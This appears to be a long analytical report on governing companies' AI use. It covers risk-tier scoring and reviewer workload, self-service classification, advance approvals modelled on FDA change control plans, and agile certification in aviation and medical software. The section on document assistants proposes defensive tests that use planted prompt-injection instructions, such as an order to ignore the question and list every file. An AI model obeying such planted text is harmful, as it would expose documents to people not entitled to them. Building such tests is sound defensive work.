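Every scoring rule lets some dangerous uses start without review and sends some harmless ones to reviewers. A stricter rule misses fewer dangerous uses but flags more harmless ones, and if reviewers are short of time, the extra cases can keep them from getting to the dangerous ones.

The invented firm from earlier gets 400 new uses a week. It has 150 reviewer hours a week and a full review takes six, so its reviewers can finish 25 reviews. Suppose eight of the 400 uses are dangerous. A strict rule flags all eight and 30% of the harmless ones, producing 126 cases. If the reviewers take these in the order they arrive, they will reach one or two of the dangerous ones in an average week. A looser rule misses two of the dangerous uses but flags only 5% of the harmless ones, producing 26 cases. The reviewers can finish nearly all of these and will usually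 reach five or six of the dangerous ones.

A more sensitive rule is therefore useful only if someone can act on what it flags. The firm could give many of the flagged uses a short review instead of a full one, as BCG suggests. The table shows the weekly workload under three splits, assuming a short review takes half an hour.

| Self-service / quick / full | Quick reviews | Full reviews | Reviewer hours |
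|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 20% / 5% | 80 | 20 | 160 |
| 75% / 10% / 15% | 40 | 60 | 380 |
| 0% / 95% / 5% | 380 | 20 | 310 |

The first row uses BCG's most favourable figures. The 80 quick reviews take 40 hours and the 20 full reviews take 120. The total, 160 hours, is far less than the 2,400 needed to review everything in full, but it still exceeds the 150 available. The backlog would grow by ten hours a week, or about 87 full reviews in a year. The firm could close the gap by shortening each quick review to 22.5 minutes.

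The second row uses the top of BCG's range for full review, which more than doubles the workload. In the third row, a reviewer looks briefly at everything that would have been self-service, which might happen if the firm used the TrustX rule and required a quick review for the medium tier. Those 300 extra half-hours alone would fill the reviewers' week. A firm should count its own cases for a month before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

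Self-service can also let riskier uses start unchecked, which a count of reviewers' hours doesn't show. If only 1% of the 300 weekly self-service uses belong in a higher tier, that is three unchecked uses a week, or 156 a year.

### Whether people agree on the tier

No published evidence shows that any of these three schemes sorts uses correctly. BCG, TrustX and GovTech Singapore do not report whether two people would put the same use in the same tier. They also do not compare their tiers with later incidents, so we do not know whether uses in the lowest tiers cause less harm. Khoo and colleagues leave validation to future work, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently.

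The TrustX examples show how easily this can happen. The paper describes commerce agents as able to make purchases and payments, and its scale assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions. Yet the example commerce agent scores 1 for action authority and is rated medium risk overall. A programmer's autocomplete tool is also rated medium, although another table in the paper lists its expected tier as low.

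Researchers have measured agreement on related tasks, mostly on the EU AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems into four risk levels. In *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues asked 16 people, seven of them with legal training, to classify eight systems under a draft of the Act. They classified half with guiding questions and half without. On the four cases that the Act clearly covers, accuracy was 65.6% (21 of 32 answers) without the questions and 71.9% (23 of 32) with them.

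Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With the questions, alpha rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the clear cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on four difficult ones. The samples are small, so the changes may be noise, but even the highest figure shows weak agreement.

Experts also disagree about risk levels. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts all rated a hiring tool high risk, but on a segmentation tool, three chose high risk, one thought the law prohibited it, and one could not tell. Two of the experts commented that the documentation did not support the rule that decided the level.

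Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, argue that many AI security assessments rely on checklists or on the assessor's own scoring, so two assessors may interpret the same evidence differently. Under the TrustX rule, a difference of one point can change the tier. Suppose a use deserves a 1 on all twelve dimensions, and the user has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 2 on each. One such error is enough to put the use in the medium tier, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

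The closest thing to a test of self-service comes from research ethics. US universities can exempt low-risk studies from full ethics review, and a group of federal agencies and universities tested an online questionnaire that researchers could use to check whether their study qualified. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that ten universities ran 542 studies through the questionnaire, while their ethics boards reviewed the same studies independently. Researchers usually finished the questionnaire in less than 15 minutes. It flagged about 30% of the studies for possible closer review, for example because they involved children.

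The questionnaire's result matched the board's decision in 81% of the 264 studies that completed the process. Agreement might have reached 94% without the disagreements caused by researchers' misunderstandings or by universities being stricter than the rules required. The more serious problem was that the questionnaire did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such as drug use or crimes, in studies that could identify the participants. The designers then added questions about it and sent those studies to the board. They could find the gap only because people had reviewed the same cases. A company that introduces self-service for AI could find such gaps by having reviewers also assess the first few hundred uses.

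### Wrong answers and convenient ones

Even a good rule fails if users misunderstand the questions. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff use an online tool to classify their own AI systems under the EU AI Act, then recorded how 67 others used it alone. Several of the 11 answered the question about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system instead of considering its intended purpose, which often led to the wrong class. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which has a different meaning in machinery law.

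Half of the first group agreed afterwards that they felt confident using the tool on their own. In the second group, 21 of the 67 struggled with particular questions. These users rated access to an expert very highly, but only 9% clicked the button for it. Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how many answers were correct, so the study identifies causes of error but gives no error rate. The participants also had help that a short intake form may lack, including definitions and worked examples.

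Users who know that certain answers mean a week's delay have a reason to avoid them, for example by not mentioning customer data or by calling an agent a drafting aid. The US health department (HHS) recommends in its *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* that researchers not have the authority to exempt their own studies, because of the potential conflict of interest. Employees who classify the risk of their own AI use have the same conflict. None of the three AI schemes measures how often people slant their answers to avoid review.

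Questions about facts are probably safer than questions that call for judgement. Someone can look up whether an assistant has permission to send email, but whether its failure would affect a team or the whole company is partly a matter of opinion. Khoo and colleagues have a central team validate and audit what developers declare, which should discourage false answers if developers expect the audit.

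A language model could instead sort uses from their descriptions. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier did well on prohibited and high-risk scenarios, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.85. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier had trouble telling limited from minimal risk, because the law defines those levels less clearly. That is tolerable if the main aim is to catch dangerous uses.

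*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports that experts agreed with 90% of the risk labels a language model gave to 138 uses of AI. They disagreed on 14 uses, which the model had labelled low risk but the experts thought had too little information to decide. The model put 62 uses in the limited or low category, so nearly a quarter of those labels had no adequate basis. An intake system should ask a person when an answer is missing.

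### Labels that go out of date, and sorting by task

Liu and colleagues concede that their scheme assesses an agent only at a single point in time. They ask users to repeat the assessment when an agent's abilities, tools or setting change. A change that requires a new review is a reassessment trigger. If the owner of the meeting summariser lets it send the emails by itself, its old tier no longer applies, but the owner has to realise this and fill in the form again. The owner may not know about a change made by the supplier.

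One tier is also a poor description of an assistant that does many things. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people often struggled to classify systems with a broad range of functions. The alternative is to sort each task when it arrives. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a system called Dynamic Tiered AgentRunner that does this on a commercial platform for managing chain businesses. It calculates a score for each task:

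risk = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × boundary + 0.15 × past failures

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The operation term is 0 for reading, 0.3 for a single change and 0.7 for a batch of changes. The objects term depends on how many records the task affects, and the boundary term is 1 if the task crosses between brands or locations. The last term is the share of similar tasks that failed in the previous 30 days.

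A task is in the Light tier if it only reads data, stays within one area and scores 0.25 or less. The agent then carries it out without a separate review. In the Standard tier, a second language model reviews the plan beforehand, and in the Full tier another model also checks the result. If a Light task turns out to require a change to the data, it moves up a tier, and the agent cannot move it back down. In every tier, the software checks the user's permissions before each action and asks a person to confirm the riskier ones.

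Pan and Hou intend the Full tier for large batches and tasks that cross boundaries, but their printed rule assigns Standard to any task that changes data and does not qualify for Light, however high its score. For example, a batch change across several brands could score 0.245 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.725, and the rule would still assign it to Standard, which has a limit of 0.60. The running system presumably works differently, and anyone who copies the rule would need to correct it.

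Over four weeks, Pan and Hou collected 537 real tasks, of which 54.7% ran as Light, 30.4% as Standard and 14.9% as Full. The rate of high-risk operations that went ahead without review was 0.5%, compared with 0.6% when every task ran as Full and 12.8% for a single agent with no such checks. Sorting was therefore about as safe as checking everything, since a difference of 0.1 percentage points is less than one task in 537. It also reduced the average cost from 9.8 cents a task to 4.1.

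About 3.4% of tasks started in the wrong tier, and 8.2% moved up while running. Pan and Hou do not explain who decided which tier was right. Their 54.7% was measured, unlike BCG's 75%, but it comes from tasks on one platform, many of them simple queries, and may not apply to the assistants that employees make for themselves.

Sorting by task avoids outdated labels because the system classifies each task anew. It works only where software can inspect a task before the agent acts, which rules out a chatbot on a personal account. The formula also has no term for data sensitivity. A request to read one patient's file would normally count as Light because it changes nothing, involves one record and crosses no boundary.

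## Approving a class of uses or changes in advance

Even with a good sorting rule, reviewers may assess the same kind of use repeatedly. If ten departments each build an assistant that answers questions about their own manuals, ten full reviews will mostly repeat the same work. An advance approval is one decision that covers every later use or change that meets stated conditions. Reviewers examine the conditions once, and after that someone only has to check whether each new case meets them. Boston Consulting Group applies the same idea in its reusable playbooks for familiar uses.

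Like intake questions, the conditions should be about facts that someone can look up. If a condition were "the assistant is low risk", the person checking would have to repeat the risk assessment.

### Predetermined change control plans

Medical device regulation has the most developed scheme for this kind of advance approval. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) reports 53,315 applications for such changes to the 1,678 devices that had received FDA premarket approval by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. Software that learns from data could need even more, because its maker can easily retrain it every month.

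A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), authorised with a medical device, lists changes the device's maker may later make without a new application. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), this August 2025 version has the same three parts and six worked scenarios as the FDA's December 2024 text.

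The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or a person will make them, and whether they will reach every device or only those at some hospitals. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker sets the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data away from the people and programs that train the model. The maker compares each new version with the original device and the previous version. If a change fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it records the failure and does not release the change.

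The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The FDA also suggests a table linking every change to the methods that support it, which would make it easy to spot a change without a test.

Suitable changes include better accuracy after retraining, compatibility with new equipment, and improved performance for a particular group of patients within the population the device already serves. They must stay within the device's intended use. A change that is not in the plan still requires a new application if it is significant enough to need permission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

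A listed change can also need a new application if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In one of the FDA's scenarios, a manufacturer retrains, as planned, software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. In another, retrained monitoring software turns out to predict a patient's deterioration before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise this under the plan, because the protocol has no method for testing predictions.

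An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is only advice. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that a manufacturer risks enforcement action, including seizure of the device, if it departs from its plan without authorisation.

### One example from start to finish

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software that analyses pictures of skin lesions to help primary care clinicians reach a diagnosis. The manufacturer has validated it with one camera and wants it to run on smartphones and tablets too. The manufacturer's plan allows this if the new device has a two-dimensional camera that meets a minimum specification and the software reaches a set level of performance in a specified test.

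After the FDA authorises the software and the plan, the manufacturer tests the software on two new smartphones. Their cameras meet the specification, and the software performs as well on them as it did originally, within the statistical limits set by the protocol. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users about the new phones, records the change in its quality system and releases the change without a new application.

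Next, the manufacturer wants to use a thermographic camera, which records heat. The plan does not mention this technology, so the manufacturer has to apply. It must also apply if it wants to offer the software directly to patients and advise them whether to see a dermatologist. The software would analyze the lesion in much the same way, but a patient may misread a result that a clinician would question. An approval for AI assistants therefore needs to specify who may use them as well as what they may do.

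Manufacturers have also used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it clears). The developers also had to compare it with the previous version in subgroups of patients.

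### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, looked at 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had plans, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

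The public descriptions of those plans were often incomplete. Ninety percent listed the permitted changes, 83% described the protocol, 74% explained how the maker would notify users, and 72% included an impact assessment. About 31 of the 43 had all four, so a hospital that bought one of the other 12 could not fully check what the maker was allowed to change.

Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found plans in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, while *Predetermined Change Control Plans* counts only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of that year. Both figures can be right only if the papers define an AI device or a plan differently. In all three counts, most AI devices have no plan.

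Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to it have not been identified. The law firm Ropes & Gray says plans take substantial work beforehand and doubts whether changes will arrive sooner. A plan could save a lot of time, since the FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise an AI device in 2024. But the manufacturer has to write and defend the plan before it knows which changes it will want. The three counts don't compare the safety of devices with and without plans, so they show that the scheme is workable but not that it is as safe as separate applications.

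### Standard changes and shared assessments

IT departments have long used a simpler form of advance approval. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, calls it a standard change. This is a low-risk, well-understood procedure that staff may carry out without asking permission each time. Installing an approved program on a laptop is a typical example. The organisation assesses the risk when it writes the procedure and again if it changes the procedure.

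Staff usually know what goes wrong with a standard change, such as installing a program, because they have made it hundreds of times. They don't have that experience with a new kind of AI assistant. A company could build it by fully reviewing the first ten or twenty assistants of that kind before writing the advance approval.

EU data protection law comes closer to what everyday AI use needs than a PCCP, which covers successive versions of one product. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to assess processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk, but one assessment may cover "a set of similar processing operations that present similar high risks". For example, European data protection authorities say a railway operator could assess video surveillance in all its stations together. Like the surveillance in each station, staff-built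 assistants are separate operations that exist side by side.

It is hard to decide which uses are similar enough to approve together. Two assistants made with the same tool may look alike even though one reads canteen menus and the other reads disciplinary files. The EU AI Act leaves a similar gap. It exempts changes to a high-risk system from a new assessment if the provider defined them in the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A company can avoid this gap in its own advance approvals by specifying the data, tools and users they cover.

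### A worked approval for document assistants

Suppose a company wants to let employees build assistants that answer questions about documents. Its reviewers might approve the whole class on the following conditions.

| | Permitted | Sends the assistant back to review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding, summarising and comparing passages | Use in decisions about a person, such as hiring or discipline |
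| Data | Internal documents that every user may already open | Customer records, health data, passwords or trade secrets |
| Model | One named model on the company's platform | A new version or supplier, until the assistant passes the tests again |
| Tools | Searching and reading one folder | Any tool that sends, edits, deletes, runs code or browses the web |
| Audience | Up to 50 employees | Customers, the public or a larger group |
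| Owner | A named employee who knows the documents | The owner leaves or changes job |
| Duration | 12 months | Expiry |

Several exit conditions in the right-hand column, such as a switch of model supplier or a wider group of users, match changes that *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) predicts in financial firms' agents. The paper recommends that developers test any material change and that risk and compliance staff approve it. Here, the reviewers have decided in advance which changes are material.

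For the tests, the owner writes 20 questions, including five whose answers are not in the documents. The company adds three documents with planted instructions, such as an order to ignore the question and list every file. The assistant takes the full set of tests three times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In every run, it must answer at least 14 of the 15 answerable questions correctly and link each answer to the passage it used. It must also say that it cannot answer the other five, and follow none of the planted instructions.

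Each kind of failure has its own pass mark, as in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), so that a good average can't hide a serious fault. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, format every structured output correctly and have no security violations.

A facilities manager might build an assistant that answers questions about boiler manuals. It meets every condition and passes the tests, so a reviewer spends half an hour confirming that it fits the approved class, and the assistant goes into use that day. Later the manager adds contracts that only her team may open. Some of the assistant's users are outside the team, so she has to remove the contracts, remove those users, or ask for a review. If she sets the assistant up to email a contractor whenever someone reports a fault, the approval no longer applies,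 just as the skin lesion plan did not apply to the heat camera.

The tests provide only weak evidence of accuracy. An assistant that answers 20 out of 20 representative questions correctly could have a true error rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 questions without a mistake, and few employees would write that many. The approval therefore relies mainly on the limits on data, tools and audience. A read-only assistant cannot delete a file, and it can reveal only what its users could already open. It can still give someone the wrong boiler pressure, so its answers have to link to the manual.

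### What the illustrative firm saves

Under the most favourable split, the invented firm's reviewers had 80 quick reviews and 20 full ones a week, which took 160 of their 150 available hours. Suppose half of the full reviews now match an approved pattern and need only a half-hour check. The weekly load becomes

80 × 0.5 + 10 × 6 + 10 × 0.5 = 105 hours

This leaves 45 hours a week to spare. Each match saves five and a half hours, so the firm could stop the backlog growing with far fewer matches. With two a week, the load is 149 hours.

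Writing an approval also takes time. If a pattern takes 60 hours to prepare, it takes 11 matches to save that much time, so the firm should start with kinds of use that come up often. The firm will have to find the first 60 hours while its reviewers are already behind.

The savings depend on which uses match. If the document assistants would have received a quick review anyway, replacing it with a half-hour check saves nothing. The firm therefore needs patterns for uses that now take six hours to review. These are the riskier or less familiar uses, and the hardest to describe safely in advance. A mistake in a pattern also matters more than a mistake in one review, because a badly written condition would affect every use that depended on it. At ten matches a week, about 520 uses would rely on the firm's patterns after a year.

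### Where the comparison with medical devices fails

A medical device has a fixed intended use, and the FDA judges each planned change against it. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed use, so an advance approval for "the chatbot" would give reviewers nothing to judge a change against. The worked approval avoids this problem by covering one purpose and removing the tools that other purposes would need. An employee can still use the boiler assistant for something else, such as pasting in a colleague's sick note and asking for advice.

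A stated intended use does not stop this kind of stretching even in medicine, where device makers have lawyers and face legal penalties. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* cites a review that found makers of nearly a fifth of AI devices marketed in the United States described capabilities beyond the uses the FDA had cleared.

The maker's role is harder to replace. A device manufacturer has test data, statisticians and a quality system, and it decides when the software changes. The facilities manager has none of these, and the supplier can change the model without asking her. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that even an authorised plan does not allow a manufacturer to replace the model without restriction.

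Chishti and colleagues show how such changes can affect a model's output. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models through the company's website, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logins and databases was fairly consistent across models, but the format of structured data often differed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its results in extra information. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next, though the model's visible name hadn't changed. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, but with so few runs, the difference could also have been ordinary variation.

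Chishti and colleagues propose that the organisation using a model should write its own requirements and rerun its tests before adopting an update. This is sensible, but someone has to notice the update, and suppliers rarely give precise version details. They also set their pass marks by intuition and could not tell whether their 25 prompts covered the failures that matter.

A company can close part of the gap by having a central team act as the manufacturer. The team would choose the model, keep the test documents and rerun the tests, while the employee supplies the questions and knows the right answers. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a stricter design for lending decisions, which locks the model and allows changes only to the harness, meaning the software and instructions around the model. Each proposed change has to pass a gate. In a simulation, the gated version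 accepted at most four changes per run, compared with up to 13 without a gate. The simulation contained no language model, so it cannot show whether a real agent would stay safe. A company also can't lock a model it doesn't control, such as the one behind a supplier's chatbot.

US regulators replaced their guidance to banks on the risks of financial models in April 2026, but the new version excludes generative AI and agents. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* concludes that US supervisors offer no template for controlling changes to agents.

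### Gradual drift beyond the conditions

A series of changes can be unacceptable overall even if each one is acceptable. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug testing, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the last. They treat an update as acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens no other by more than a set margin.

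Suppose software detects 90% of ill patients and the margin is two percentage points. Each update detects two points fewer but clears slightly more healthy patients. If the manufacturer compares each update only with the latest version, five updates can pass, and the software then detects only 80%. A comparison with the original would stop the second update. But if the manufacturer compares updates only with the original, software that had improved to 95% could fall back to 88% and still pass. The FDA's advice to compare with both versions addresses both problems.

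Chance errors in testing add to the drift. If a manufacturer proposes 20 harmful updates and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, performance regularly deteriorated under simple approval rules. They proposed rules that limit errors over the whole series of tests, partly by setting an error budget that all the tests share. These rules reduced the deterioration without blocking many good updates.

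That result assumes that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier guarantee fails if the data change over time. Office documents and the questions people ask about them change constantly, so a company cannot rely on that guarantee. The company can still keep the first set of test questions and compare every new score with both the original and the latest one. The central team should keep some questions secret, or owners will adjust their assistants to pass the specific questions they have seen.

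Test scores do not reveal a gradual change of purpose. The boiler assistant might first take on fire regulations, then insurance terms, then complaints from tenants, each looking like a minor extension. Limits on folders and tools catch some of this. When the approval expires each year, a reviewer can look for the rest by comparing what people now ask the assistant with what the owner first described. Comparing it with last year's description could miss small changes that add up over several years, as testing only against the latest version does.

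Proposals also differ on how strict the exit conditions should be when a supplier changes the model. *Recursive Governance* proposes suspending the agent immediately, discarding the record of its normal behaviour and reinstating it only after a new validation. The paper allows no exceptions for two of its tiers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies, warns that a full procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI. It would require extra steps only for material changes, such as those that move results by more than a preset threshold.

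Suspension could be a heavy burden for the illustrative firm. If each of 520 assistants needed 15 minutes of a person's time after a model update, the work would take 130 hours, nearly all the reviewers' time for a week. Employees might go back to personal chatbots while their assistants were suspended. A materiality threshold would not remove the need for testing, because the firm cannot tell whether results have changed until it measures them. If most of the testing were automated, the firm could keep low-risk assistants running while it tested them and suspend only those that can do more damage.

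## Gathering safety evidence in small steps: medical and aviation software

A company that retests its AI assistants after every update has to decide what evidence to keep and when to produce it. Makers of aircraft and medical software face the same decision, but their regulators expect detailed documentation and their customers want new versions sooner. Some makers now produce the evidence for each change as they make it, instead of leaving the paperwork to the end of a project. A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan may not have to file a new application for a change, but it still has to test and record the change.

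In the older waterfall method, a team finishes all the requirements, then the design, then the code, then the tests. Agile development, which a group of programmers set out in a manifesto in 2001, splits the work into short cycles. In Scrum, the most common version, a team picks a few items from a prioritised list, completes them in a "sprint" of up to a month and shows the result to its users. A "definition of done" lists everything the team must finish before an item counts as complete. Under the manifesto, working software matters more than comprehensive documentation, so many people in regulated industries doubted that they could use agile development.

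*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes the drawbacks of the waterfall method at a firm that makes flight control software. Agreeing on requirements could take six months, and pilots often gave feedback only during flight tests. New versions typically reached aircraft every two years, and by then some features were no longer useful.

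### The aviation standard

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe judge airborne software against DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. It has five levels, which depend on what could happen if the software failed (Ferreira Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023, *Beyond Tradition*).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths | 71 | 43 |
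| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 41 |
| C | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 34 |
| D | Slightly heavier workload, some discomfort | 26 | 9 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must demonstrate, for example that the code matches the design. The number of objectives falls only slightly from Level A to Level C, but some of them become much easier to meet. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

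Suppose an autopilot holds altitude only if the sensors are valid, the actuators are healthy and there is no critical fault. A single test in which all three conditions are met could run every statement. Level B requires a second test, in which the autopilot does not engage. Level A requires four tests, one with all three conditions met and one for each condition failing alone.

DO-178C also requires traceability, meaning a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links run from system requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones, then to source code, and also from the requirements to test cases and their results. Reviewers can follow the links in either direction to find the test for a requirement or the reason a piece of code exists. For many of the objectives, someone other than the person who did the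 work must verify it.

DO-178C lets developers produce this evidence in stages. They start by writing five plans that describe how they will work, and they must then follow those plans. Regulators usually audit a project four times: after the planning, when at least half the code is ready, when at least half the tests are ready, and at the end. The last audit still decides whether the software is acceptable, but by then the regulator has seen much of the evidence. Ferreira Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that nothing in the standard forbids agile methods, though they accept that a team would have to adapt them considerably.

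### The medical standard

IEC 62304 is the internationally accepted framework for developing and maintaining medical device software (RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*). It has three safety classes. Class A is for software that cannot create an unacceptable risk of harm, Class B for software that could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C for software that could cause death or a serious injury. All three classes require a plan, written requirements and system tests. Classes B and C also require a documented architecture, and only Class C requires a detailed design for every unit.

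The manufacturer may consider safeguards outside the software when choosing the class. If a mechanical valve stops a pump from delivering a dangerous dose, the pump's control software may belong in a lower class.

*Agile vs Waterfall for Medical Device Software* (Chen, 2026) notes that IEC 62304 does not prescribe a development method either. But manufacturers and regulators were unsure which agile practices were acceptable. AAMI, a US association for medical technology, first published advice on this in 2012, in a technical report called TIR45. According to the abstract of the second edition, *Guidance on the use of AGILE practices* (AAMI, 2023), enough manufacturers had used agile methods by then that the appropriate practices could be documented. The FDA added this edition to its list of recognised standards in May 2025 (Chen, 2026).

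According to the consultancy Johner Institute, two of the report's main points are that documentation has to meet developers' needs as well as the regulations, and that manufacturers need effective change management because being able to change software quickly makes it tempting to do so carelessly. FDA recognition shows that a US regulator accepts agile methods in principle, but not that devices made this way have fewer faults.

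### One change, step by step

A change at Umer's firm shows how small steps work. While testing the autopilot's altitude hold, the team saw the aircraft's nose pitch up and down too much in turbulence. Within the same sprint, it narrowed the permitted deviation from 100 feet to 50 feet either side of the target altitude. The steps below combine Umer's description of the team's process with software other researchers have built to automate parts of similar work.

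The change starts as a formal request. Configuration management specialists, who track every version of the software and its documents, record and assess the request before anyone edits the code.

The next step is impact analysis, in which an engineer follows the trace links from the altitude requirement to the low-level requirements, code and tests that depend on it. *CertiA360* (Dantas Macedo, Fernandes and Ferreira Ribeiro, 2025) describes a prototype of the same name that would do this automatically. It combines data from a team's requirements, task and code databases, then maps everything a change request affects.

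The developers then revise the low-level requirements, the design and the code. A separate team updates the tests for the new limit and runs them, along with older tests of functions that the change should not affect. At Level A, the team must also show again that the tests cover every condition.

*From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (Ferreira Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva, 2025) describes a program called the Certification Manager Tool, which starts when a developer asks to merge new work into the shared code. It copies any new requirements into IBM DOORS, the database that most aerospace firms use for requirements, and writes a document describing them. It also records which files changed and who changed them. At the end of the sprint, someone starts a second program that gathers these records into a package, and a person checks that nothing is missing.

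In Umer's process, two groups then have to accept the result. The product owners, who include a pilot and systems engineers, check that the autopilot behaves as they need, and certification specialists check the evidence. If both groups accept it, the team has a certifiable increment, meaning a working version with all the evidence a regulator would ask for.

A certifiable increment still has to be certified, and it would need flight tests before anyone could use it. Flight tests are so expensive that Umer's firm kept its audits and approvals tied to the final release. Working in small steps gave the firm earlier evidence and feedback, but the firm did not put new software into aircraft every month.

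### What researchers knew by 2018

For *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (2018), Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues searched for research published between 2001 and 2017 and found 34 relevant papers, 14 of them from the last two years of that period. Five papers mentioned lower costs as a benefit of agile methods, and four mentioned better quality. Nine named the heavy demand for documentation as a challenge, and nine named the need to plan safety work in advance. These figures show how many papers discussed each topic, not how large the benefits were.

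Kasauli and colleagues also held a workshop with experts from six large Swedish companies. The companies saw the greatest need for new ideas in long-term infrastructure, such as tools that partly automate traceability. Only three of the 34 papers offered a solution related to traceability. The newer aviation tools are meant to fill this gap.

### Evidence for the newer tools

There are no published measurements of the time either tool saves. Ferreira Ribeiro and colleagues developed theirs over three years with the aerospace subcontractor Critical Software and specialists who had more than 20 years' experience. They write that automation "drastically" reduces manual effort but do not report hours before and after. The tool produces two of the documents that DO-178C requires, one listing the software requirements and one listing everything that makes up a version. They chose these two as the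 hardest. They call the others trivial but had not yet built them. They do not report that a regulator has accepted a package made with the tool.

There is less evidence for CertiA360. Aerospace experts gave favourable feedback, but Dantas Macedo and colleagues do not state how many there were, and tests in industry were still under way. The tool also lacks the formal qualification that aviation requires when a team relies on a program's output without checking it by hand. A company would therefore have to check CertiA360's maps itself, because a missed trace link could cause engineers to skip a test they need.

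Umer compares figures from two Level A projects at one unnamed firm, both for the same aircraft. One team used an adapted form of Scrum to build five autopilot modes. The other used the waterfall method to build a system that helps avoid collisions with the ground.

| | Scrum project | Waterfall project |
|---|---|---|
| Team members | 28 | 25 |
| Duration | 7 months | Nearly 9 months |
| System requirements | 18 | 12 |
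| High-level requirements counted | 74 | 22 |
| Hours per high-level requirement | 17 | 72 |
| Defects per high-level requirement | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Average days to find a defect | 6 | 24 |
| Average days to fix a defect | 4 | 18 |
| Share of effort spent on rework | 13% | 22% |
| Defects found after release | 0 | 2 |

Umer's headline result is a 76% reduction in effort per requirement. But Scrum encourages teams to divide requirements into smaller pieces, which each take less time. Umer acknowledges this problem, and we can estimate its effect from the table. Multiplying the number of requirements by the hours per requirement gives 74 × 17 = 1,258 hours for the Scrum project and 22 × 72 = 1,584 for the other. That is about 70 hours per system requirement with Scrum and 132 without, a reduction of 47%.

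The difference in defects disappears when they are counted per system requirement. The Scrum project had about 18 or 19 defects and the waterfall project about 12, which is roughly one per requirement in both. System requirements also vary in size, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows how much the result depends on what one counts.

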